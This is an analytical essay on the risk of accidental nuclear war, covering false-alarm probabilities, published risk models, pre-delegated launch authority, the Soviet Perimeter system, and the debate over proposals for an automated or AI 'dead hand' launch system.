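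NORAD's procedures once took account of whether an attack was expected. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as the infrared satellites and the radars. Positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a false alarm from either the satellites or the radars would have been enough for that assessment. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

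Acting on a warning from only one system removes most of the benefit of having two. If each system independently gives an average of one ten-minute false alarm a year, the chance that both will give false alarms at the same time during a 30-day crisis is about three in a million. The chance of at least one false alarm from either system is about 15 per cent. The president might also count the crisis twice, by giving a report extra weight because of the crisis when officers had already reported "high confidence" partly for the same reason.

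### What a few more minutes can reveal

Bayes' rule also explains why waiting helps. After the crisis alarm, the odds are ten to one that the attack is real. Another radar, further along the missiles' supposed path, should detect 19 out of 20 real attacks, but it detects nothing. That result is 20 times more likely if there is no attack, so the odds fall to one to two. If another independent, equally reliable radar also detects nothing, the odds fall to one to 40, and the probability of an attack has dropped from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. Positive reports raise the odds in the same way, so more time also makes leaders surer of a real attack.

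Waiting helps only if it brings new evidence. Spending three more minutes looking at a faulty display would not change the odds, and neither would checking a second display fed by the same computer.

If a missile's flight is shorter, the president may have to decide before the later observations arrive. On Blair's timeline, the radars report before the decision deadline for a 30-minute flight, but for a 20-minute flight the president may have only satellite data.

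Barrett and colleagues use a formula for how often officers would run out of time. They assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) they treat 3.5 minutes as the most likely average, which gives these results:

| Minutes available | Share of false alarms still unresolved |
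|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 7 | 14% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 0 | 100% |

In Barrett and colleagues' model, losing about two and a half minutes doubles the share of false alarms that are still unresolved at the deadline. They say they chose an exponential distribution for the time it takes to resolve an alarm for mathematical reasons, and had little data to test it. The results could understate the risk if a few alarms are much harder to resolve than the rest.

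### Published models

Since the early 1980s, analysts have tried to estimate the yearly probability that a false alarm will lead to war. Bernard Bereanu modeled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one interlocked machine, in which an American false alarm could trigger an American launch and then a Soviet one. Marsh rejected the model because people, not computers, made the decisions at each stage.

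Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, examined how the risk depends on when a country launches, comparing launch on impact, on attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each policy, they devised a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the country could not respond to a real attack because its command system had failed or the enemy had destroyed its forces. They included the codes that unlock the weapons and what they called a "very crude" estimate of how many forces would survive. The later models estimate only the risk of a mistaken launch.

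In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the warning and launch sequence in a crisis. They found that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning, which they thought both governments expected to do in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

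At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include 21 conferences on a possible threat. Only about one in 30 such conferences would have to outlast the time available for there to be an even chance of at least one doing so during the crisis. But the estimate depends on treating the conferences as potential triggers, which Marsh objected to in the earlier work by Sennott and Crissey. The chance of war would also be lower than 50 per cent, because someone would still have to order the launch.

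Barrett and colleagues tried to include that last step. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in a mistaken launch, and assumed that alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate. They took their alarm rates from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one. Their most likely figure for US-Russian crises was one every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew a value for each input from its range, and repeated this 10,000 times. They ran the model once assuming that leaders might launch at any time, and once assuming that leaders would launch only in a crisis.

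| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability a year | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median probability a year | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 per cent range | 0.0002–0.07 | 0.00001–0.05 |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom. The inputs that contributed most to this spread included the time available for a decision, the number of threat assessment conferences and the chance that a leader would launch. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries kept their missile submarines far enough away for their missiles to take as long to arrive as an ICBM, the median in the first case fell from 0.009 to 0.003. Their model also included nuclear terrorist attacks that a government might mistake for an enemy strike, but these produced far fewer serious alarms than ordinary errors did.

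No leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues had almost no cases from which to estimate how likely it is. They began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the times a leader could have launched and did not. After n such cases, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). They had one case from calm periods, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gave an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases from crises, so the average stayed at one in two.

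Those figures seem high, and they have a large effect. A rough calculation reproduces much of the model's estimate of the risk in calm periods. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years, in each of two countries, come to about 1.7 a year, or 63 in the 37 years the model covers. If none of them led to a missile attack conference, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 65 chance of doing so. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by 1/3 gives a risk of about 0.009 a year.

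Halving the number of alarms barely changes the calm-period estimate. Fewer alarms mean fewer chances of a mistake, but also fewer past cases in which officers stopped one, so the rule assigns a higher risk to each remaining alarm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this partly offsets any fall in the alarm rate. The estimate therefore depends less on NORAD's records than it appears to, and mostly on the number of years without a launch and an assumption about how a leader would behave.

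They do not claim much precision, and advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. They think some inputs are too high, but that leaving out some types of failure would make the total too low.

Other estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk that deterrence will fail at about 1 per cent a year, which gives a child born today worse than even odds of avoiding nuclear war over an 85-year life. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) applies Bayes' rule to three possible causes: a direct crisis, a false alarm or accident, and a conventional war that escalates. It puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 per cent. At a constant rate, 50 per cent over 66 years is also about 1 per cent a year.

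Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.009 a year is close to Hellman's 1 per cent, but this does little to confirm either estimate, because Barrett's covers only mistaken US or Russian launches. If both were accurate, false alarms would account for nearly all the danger of nuclear war, which is hard to believe given how close the Cuban Missile Crisis came to war in other ways. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, separates 14 interrelated scenarios by factors such as whether a conventional war comes first and whether there is a false alarm. This makes it clearer what each probability refers to, but using the model still requires estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

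### Whether the safety record is reassuring

No country has launched a nuclear missile on a false alarm, and some writers take this as proof that the safeguards work. A commentator in Warrior Maven calls talk of near misses "greatly exaggerated" and cites the Senate's 1980 finding that the United States had never convened a missile attack conference. The commentator also reports that, in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars, nobody they met knew of a president being asked to consider using a nuclear weapon during an alarm. This evidence is a fair reply to people who describe the American alarms as minutes from war, but it does not cover Russia, where Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated in 1995.

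Decades without a mistaken launch do not show that the risk is small. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 such years are enough to reject, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of no mistaken launch in 37 years. None of the six threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, but by the same test the chance of one doing so could still be almost 40 per cent.

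Hellman therefore wants analysts to study near misses as well as disasters. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000 and so looked like the safest aircraft in the world to anyone who counted only crashes. Before then, its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the 2000 crash, a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire.

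A near miss can also show that a safeguard works. In 1980, direct sensor feeds exposed the error, as intended. The 1983 false alarm is weaker evidence of safety because the Soviet system depended partly on an engineer who distrusted it, and another duty officer might have been less sceptical.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the case for pessimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. In one, backups, training and learning from mistakes can make such systems very reliable. In the other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan thought the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better. He argued that backups can themselves cause trouble, and that organisations have reasons to play down their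 errors instead of learning from them.

The American false alarms provide some evidence for each side. NORAD learned from the 1979 alarm and set up a separate test site, but a different fault produced another false warning of attack within seven months. The automatic links meant to carry a real warning to every command post had also spread the false one.

Defenders of prompt launch also weigh the risks differently. The Hudson Institute distinguishes "Type A" risks, the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, from "Type B" risks, accidents, and describes a tension between the two in command systems. Someone who most fears a deliberate attack may accept a small chance of a mistaken launch without disputing how often false alarms occur.

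Newer data could settle part of the argument by showing whether conferences kept increasing after 1983 and how long officers took to resolve them. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, which may be why they knew of no later American cases.

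## Cold War systems that delegated or automated part of the launch decision

A government that waits for the first explosions cannot start a war over a false alarm, but those explosions may kill the people who would order retaliation. An attack on leaders and their communications, which planners call decapitation, needs far fewer warheads than an attack on a thousand silos. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) quotes the retired general Brent Scowcroft calling it "one of the most efficient kinds of attack" from a military point of view. Many of the US president's legal successors also work in Washington. Scowcroft said in 1981 that, apart from the secretaries of state and defence, these successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command.

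A state can prepare for this by giving other people launch authority in advance, or by building a communication system that can survive the attack and send the launch order. The United States did both. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which also used machines to determine when to transfer launch authority.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over American territory. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization for emergencies. A February 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

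Officials then spent more than two years turning the authorization into detailed instructions. According to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers, Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a June 1958 meeting, Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil, or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

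Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), and revisions continued into 1960. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired at it by a submarine, and major attacks on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. For forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. Burr notes that if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

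The surviving text is stricter about retaliation for an attack on the United States itself. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies when a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", when approved procedures have authenticated it, and when the head of Strategic Air Command cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. This wording suggests retaliation after an attack, not launch on warning. What he could do under those conditions is still classified. Under the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, that commander had to warn his aircrews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, so a president who regained contact could still stop them.

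Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a RAND analyst, described looser limits in practice. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that communications between Washington and the Pacific commander in Hawaii, Admiral Harry Felt, failed for part of every day. He also wrote that Felt had passed similar authority down to his own subordinates, some of whom regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg is right, the loss of contact that Eisenhower treated as a sign of catastrophe happened daily in the Pacific, and the authority had spread well beyond six or seven people.

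Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. Johnson approved new instructions in 1964 that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and NORAD received limited authority of its own. Retired Vice Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress in 1976 that NORAD had received this authority out of concern about responding fast enough at a time when warning systems were poorer.

Declassified documents also describe a plan called Furtherance. If an attack killed the president or left him missing, the plan called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country was responsible and even if the attack had been conventional. In October 1968, Johnson approved changes that called instead for a limited response against "the appropriate country". The original plan shows how an order written in advance can fail to fit the actual attack, since it could have led to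 a nuclear strike on a country that had no part in it.

The public first learned of pre-delegation from a historian's article in the early 1980s, and the government released the documents only in 1998. Ellsberg found the secrecy paradoxical, because pre-delegation can deter a decapitating attack only if the enemy knows about it. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, wrote publicly that the arrangements should make the response to a decapitating attack "an all-out, unrestrained one", but declined to describe them. Borning mentions a possible "fail-deadly" mode, in which forces would launch if they had heard nothing for some time, but adds that any such plans would be highly classified.

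Blair reported that President Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled back pre-delegation in about 1993 but let the military keep the codes it already held. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted sources who said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. The White House would not comment, and nobody outside the government knows what authority commanders have today.

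### Rockets that carried the order

A commander with the authority to order a launch also needs a way to send the order. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft with a general and a battle staff in the air around the clock, so that an attack on the ground could not destroy every command post. It also had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which entered service in 1963 on small rockets in Nebraska and later moved to a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. The rockets and missiles carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. A crew would record the launch order and fire the rocket, which would transmit the order to forces below.

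From 1,000 km up, a transmitter on such a rocket has a direct line to receivers as far as 3,400 km away in every direction, even if the explosions have wrecked every telephone line and radio mast on the ground. The rocket only relayed an order that a person had already given. The air force retired the system in 1991.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a decapitation strike in the early 1980s. According to Borning, a Pentagon planning document leaked to the press in 1982 based American nuclear strategy on decapitation. The United States was also due to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, though analysts disagreed about whether these could reach the command centres around Moscow.

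Perimeter went on duty in 1985. In the usual account, leaders who feared an attack would switch it on, and it would then run a series of checks. The first three rows of this table follow IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Have leaders switched the system on? | It looks for explosions | Nothing happens |
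| Do sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil? | It tests the links to the General Staff's war room | It goes on monitoring |
| Do any of those links still work? | It waits, probably for 15 minutes to an hour, and shuts down if there are no more signs of attack | Launch authority passes to the officers in a protected bunker |
| Do those officers order a launch? | Command rockets broadcast the launch codes | No launch |

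According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the sensors measured ground tremors, light and air pressure. Measuring all three makes it much harder to mistake another event for a nuclear explosion than measuring only one. An earthquake produces tremors without a flash, and lightning does not shake the ground for miles around. The timing also helps, because a detector 34 km from a nuclear explosion would register the flash at once, the tremor after about six seconds and the pressure wave after about 100 seconds.

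Beudot describes three duty officers deep beneath the Ural Mountains. If they gave the order, command rockets would climb above the country and transmit launch codes to the surviving ICBMs, whose silos would open even if their crews were dead. He puts the rockets' height at thirty miles, which seems too low, because a line-of-sight transmitter at that height reaches only about 780 km and the Soviet silo fields stretched thousands of kilometres from Ukraine into Siberia. Either the rockets flew much higher or each had to pass close to the missiles it was meant to launch.

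Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of launch authority. Eisenhower's commanders had to judge for themselves whether an attack had occurred and whether national leaders were out of reach, whereas Perimeter used sensors and communication tests to determine this for the bunker crew. The missiles would still launch only if the crew ordered it. How much this protected against a mistake would depend on the crew's instructions, since officers ordered to fire whenever they received authority would have added little judgement of their own.

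### Documents, recollections and rumours

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Blair brought it to Western attention in a 1993 newspaper article. Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on their communications, replied a few months later with the article *The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch* and later described the system in a book. David Hoffman, an American journalist, drew on Yarynich and other Soviet insiders for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

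The evidence is strongest for the command rockets. In a test in November 1984, a signal from a command rocket launched an SS-18 missile from the Baikonur range in Kazakhstan. The main accounts also include the bunker crew, and Podvig describes a system with people in it. The exact checks and waiting times are less certain because they come from recollections, not published Soviet documents.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, the true "Dead Hand", but the leadership rejected it and chose one with duty officers. The rejected proposal may be the source of the popular image of a computer that launches the missiles by itself. The people who knew the system best have said that a human makes the final decision, though outsiders cannot rule out that engineers built more than they admitted.

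Other claims have much weaker support. *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System*, a page on a website about mysterious radio stations, discusses possible links between Perimeter and "the Buzzer", a Russian shortwave station that broadcasts a monotonous tone. In its account of Yarynich's career, the page says that the "new" Soviet leader Yuri Andropov appointed him to a post in 1984. Andropov had been in power since November 1982 and died in February 1984, so the page is unreliable on details.

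Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. Both had an interest in making retaliation look certain, and neither gave details that outsiders could check.

### Whether Perimeter made it easier to wait

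Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against a hasty launch. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because the officers in the bunker could still retaliate if the attack was real and the leader died. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow, and someone could switch the system off again.

Suppose a leader who waits has a 60 per cent chance of dying before giving an order. Without a backup, waiting reduces the chance of retaliation to 40 per cent. A backup that works nine times out of ten raises it to 94 per cent. Waiting then lowers that chance by six percentage points instead of sixty, so the leader has much less reason to act on a doubtful radar report.

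This calculation concerns only the launch order. Perimeter did nothing to protect the missiles, and the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States did. Yesin warned in 2018 that Russia would have few missiles left to fire by the time Perimeter acted. The system could calm a leader who feared being killed, but a leader who feared losing the silos also needed missiles that could survive an attack, such as the mobile ones the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1985. The argument is a reasonable prediction about how leaders would behave, made by a man who had helped to build such systems, but there is no known crisis in which a leader switched Perimeter on and then felt able to wait.

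The most common objection is that the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American planners who did not know about it from considering a decapitation strike. Secrecy weakens Yarynich's argument less, because only the Soviet leader had to know that retaliation was assured. But it did mean that the Soviet Union built a dangerous system without gaining its full value as a deterrent.

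A false trigger is a more serious worry. One event could satisfy both the check for an explosion and the check for lost communications. A nuclear accident, a terrorist bomb or a single unauthorised missile that hit Moscow would set off the sensors and might also cut the lines to the General Staff. This is unlikely to cause a false trigger in calm times, because the system would have to be on already. In a crisis it would be on, and the bunker crew would have few ways to find out what had happened.

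Once the rockets had sent the codes, there might be nobody with the authority to stop the war. A surviving minister who wanted to negotiate, or who knew that the attack was limited or came from another country, could not recall the missiles. Scowcroft saw the same difficulty in American plans for a limited nuclear war, which assumed that Washington could communicate with Moscow, even though the most efficient attack would kill the people it needed to talk to.

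### The American argument over computers

In the United States, the public argument was about computers, and it intensified after President Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles in March 1983. Part of his Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. Borning calculates that the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving national leaders virtually no time to decide.

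Senators questioned administration officials about this at a hearing in April 1984. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledged that the defence might have to activate itself. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether a mistake by the system could provoke a Soviet launch, and Cooper's answers did not reassure him.

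The officials made the fair point that firing at incoming missiles is much less dangerous than firing missiles at a country. Borning agreed that activating the defence by mistake would be less serious than launching an ICBM, but he was more concerned about what might follow. Some of the proposed defences used nuclear explosions, and others would be carried up by missiles launched from submarines, which Soviet officers could easily mistake for an attack. General James Abrahamson, the head of the programme, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, but Borning objected that this was the worst possible time for an accident.

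Richard Garwin, the physicist who supported launch under attack, proposed something closer to an automated response. If American submarines became vulnerable, about 50 Minuteman missiles would launch on infrared satellite evidence alone. They would fly unarmed until a coded command armed them. Planners would settle the whole response beforehand, and the president or a stand-in would decide only whether a massive attack was under way.

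Garwin calculated that random signals would almost never set off such a system. If a missile received a thousand random signals every minute, the chance of one matching a 20-digit code in a given year would be about one in 190 billion. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it highly misleading, because random signals were never the main danger. Garwin's plan would drop the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. Also, Soviet radar operators who saw 50 missiles approaching could not know they were unarmed.

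#### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A federal district judge dismissed his case against the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in July 1984, ruling that it raised political questions. Johnson appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case in July 1985. An unofficial transcript of the hearing survives as *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985).

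His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that launching on an electronic warning in peacetime could start a nuclear war without the declaration that only Congress can make. She also argued that it would hand the president's power as commander-in-chief to a computer, which even Congress could not approve. She excluded missile defences from the complaint.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the question was whether launch on warning belonged in court at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that presidents may order limited military action without a declaration of war. When a judge asked whether firing nuclear missiles would be limited, Penrose said it would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," the judge replied. Penrose also argued that Congress had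 approved the capability by paying for it, but a judge rejected that argument. But the judges were not all on Johnson's side. One suggested that a machine able to respond to an attack would be a powerful deterrent.

Brisson had more trouble when a judge asked whether the capability already existed. She first said that the complaint claimed it did, then that it was openly threatened and certainly possible, and finally that the complaint might need amending. In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

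A launch-under-attack option had been in the American war plan since 1979, but the plan was secret, and having the option did not mean the United States had a policy of using it. Johnson's claim about computers was also weaker than his claim about time, because only the president could order a launch. He had a better case for saying that a few minutes might leave the president little to do except agree.

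A second suit relied more on that argument. It claimed that the Pentagon was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the short decision times in effect gave the president's powers to subordinates. The suit was still before the federal court in San Francisco when Borning wrote in 1987. No court later ruled that launch on warning was unconstitutional.

#### Borning on reliability

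Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worried about systems that would leave officers less time to catch errors, and about errors that coincide with a crisis. He did not claim that a faulty chip was about to start a war, since officers had caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 in time.

One of his examples is the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together they looked like the start of a war. In fact, the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

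His central argument is that mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, the written description of what it must do, but not that the specification covers everything that will happen. Such a proof would not have prevented the Thule alarm of 1960, because nobody had thought of the Moon when they described what the radar should do. Engineers usually find gaps like this by using a system for a long time in real conditions, but they can't do that with a system designed for a nuclear crisis, because it would take many crises.

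He also thought that backups did not solve the problem, because they add complexity of their own. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. A correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would start out of step. They did, which delayed the launch at the last minute. At the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in 1975, one fire in a tray of cables disabled many of the supposedly separate safety systems.

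Borning was partly criticising bad engineering that the Pentagon could fix. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use its worldwide command computers succeeded. A general in charge of combat operations at NORAD once picked up a special telephone to the Pentagon to show a visitor, but nothing happened because he did not know he had to dial 0. Better equipment and training would help with failures like these, but not with events that nobody had imagined.

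The argument also makes riding out an attack look less reliable. Retaliation after the first explosions depends on radios, computers and command posts working in conditions that nobody can reproduce, including the electrical pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. The pulse from a 1962 test in the Pacific put out streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, 800 miles away. Perimeter had the same weakness, because Soviet engineers could test whether a command rocket would launch a missile, but not whether the sensors and the bunker would work during a nuclear war.

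## The argument that faster weapons require automated launch decisions

Borning and other critics argued in the 1980s against software that would act before anyone could check it. In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence argued that the United States might need such software after all. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, described an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had approved in advance and order the launch. Their argument has four premises:

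1. New weapons shorten the warning of an attack. Their examples include hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, stealthy cruise missiles and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.
2. American officers and the president can no longer detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order in the time that remains. The president might have six minutes at most.
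3. The other ways of dealing with this are worse, or at least as hard to accept.
4. A system with preprogrammed responses would be fast enough to guarantee retaliation, so an enemy would again expect to gain nothing by striking first.

They weighed three alternatives. The first is to build forces that can survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles from silos to trucks and trains. They accept that this might deter an attack, but it would overturn a modernisation plan that would cost $494 billion over ten years. The United States would also have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded. The second is to strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. They call this antithetical to American values, though preferable to the destruction of American society. The third is to place missiles close to Russia and China, so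 that their leaders have equally little time to decide and agree to negotiate. That would fail if a single nuclear power refused to take part.

The article says only that the United States "may need" the AI system and concedes that AI is "no panacea". *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) still concluded that the two men clearly favoured it. Lowther replied to the critics in October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019). He said that AI was one of four options and that the main aim had been to draw attention to a neglected command system. He also put more weight on a different threat, which was that cyber attacks, electromagnetic pulses and conventional cruise missiles could cut communications before the president's order got through, however long the main attack took to arrive.

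*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks about five years after the pair's first article, gives a fuller design. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would automate the launch recommendation by showing the president the response closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that it was on. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

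Lowther and McGiffin say this design gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has chosen the responses. But in automatic mode the software would still judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. Three possible attackers, five kinds of target, four sizes of attack and two levels of civilian casualties make 120 scenarios, and the president would need 20 hours to go through them at ten minutes each. A real attack could still differ from all of them.

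The American system would also differ greatly from Perimeter, despite the "dead hand" label. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions and then passed authority to officers in a bunker. Field points out that the American system would not necessarily wait for an explosion.

### Ten minutes from West Germany

The Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in 1983. That autumn the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. The missiles had a range of about 1,800 km, a distance they would cover in about ten minutes by the earlier formula for short flights. If Soviet leaders needed as long to authorize a launch as the Russian system reportedly takes, they could not count on doing so before the warheads landed.

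The planned force of 108 missiles, with one warhead each, could not have disarmed a country with about 1,400 ICBMs as well as submarines, but it could have killed leaders and destroyed command posts. Moscow was about 2,000 km from the West German bases, just beyond the missiles' official range, but Soviet officials did not trust that figure.

The Soviet government responded to the threat to its leaders by building Perimeter with duty officers in it and deploying mobile missiles. In 1987 it also signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. So, as far as outsiders know, a government that feared an attack could arrive in ten minutes coped without letting a machine order the launch.

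Lowther and McGiffin cite the same treaty as evidence that placing missiles near an adversary can lead to arms control. They may be right, but the pressure lasted four years, and the Oko satellites gave their false alarm while Soviet leaders were waiting for the missiles to arrive.

### Flight times of old and new weapons

Submarine missiles can arrive sooner than the Pershing II if they fly low. On a flat Earth without air, the flight time is √(2R tan θ / g), where θ is the angle at which the missile starts its unpowered flight. At 45 degrees the tangent is one, which gives the earlier formula and a flight time of 11 minutes over 2,000 km. At 20 degrees the flight takes about six and a half minutes, but the missile needs 25 per cent more speed.

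Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated how such a path would affect real submarine missiles, including how much it would heat the warhead and reduce accuracy. They found that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way, in about the time that bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. The CIA, in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), had thought Soviet missiles were unlikely to be used this way and expected crews to fly them on standard paths. The two findings are compatible, because the CIA was judging what Soviet planners would choose rather than what the missiles could do. Such attacks were possible decades before hypersonic weapons.

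This table compares approximate flight times. The figures for short ranges ignore the time a missile takes to reach full speed.

| Weapon | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic cruise missile at Mach 5 | 540 km | 6 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a low path | 2,000 km | 6.5 minutes |
| Pershing II | 1,800 km | 10 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a standard path | 2,000 km | 11 minutes |
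| Hypersonic cruise missile at Mach 5 | 1,000 km | 11 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider on an ICBM-sized rocket | 8,100 km | 27 minutes |
| ICBM | Russia to the United States | 27–30 minutes |
| Ordinary cruise missile | 1,000 km | More than an hour |

The six-minute figure comes from Richard Moore, an engineer at RAND, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile launched from an aircraft could reach its target in "as little as six minutes" (Defense One, *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology*, 2017). Unlike gliders, these missiles carry fuel and engines for much of their flight (Wright, *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, 2025). At Mach 5, or about 1.5 km a second, a missile would have to be launched within 540 km of its target to arrive in six minutes. It could threaten Washington from the Atlantic at that range. The silos in Montana are roughly 1,000 km from the Pacific, so a missile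 launched from there would take about 11 minutes to reach them, which is no faster than a submarine missile launched from twice as far away.

An ordinary cruise missile is slow but may arrive without warning. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, one of the first replies to Lowther and McGiffin, notes that its launch plume is small and that it can take an indirect route around the radars. A ground radar cannot detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is 29 km away, about two minutes before impact. Automating the launch decision cannot help if sensors have not detected the attack, because the software would have no more data than an officer. O'Brien adds that Washington has been vulnerable to this kind of attack since the Cold War. He also doubts that Poseidon, an underwater drone, poses much threat to the command system, since it cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska.

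#### Gliders

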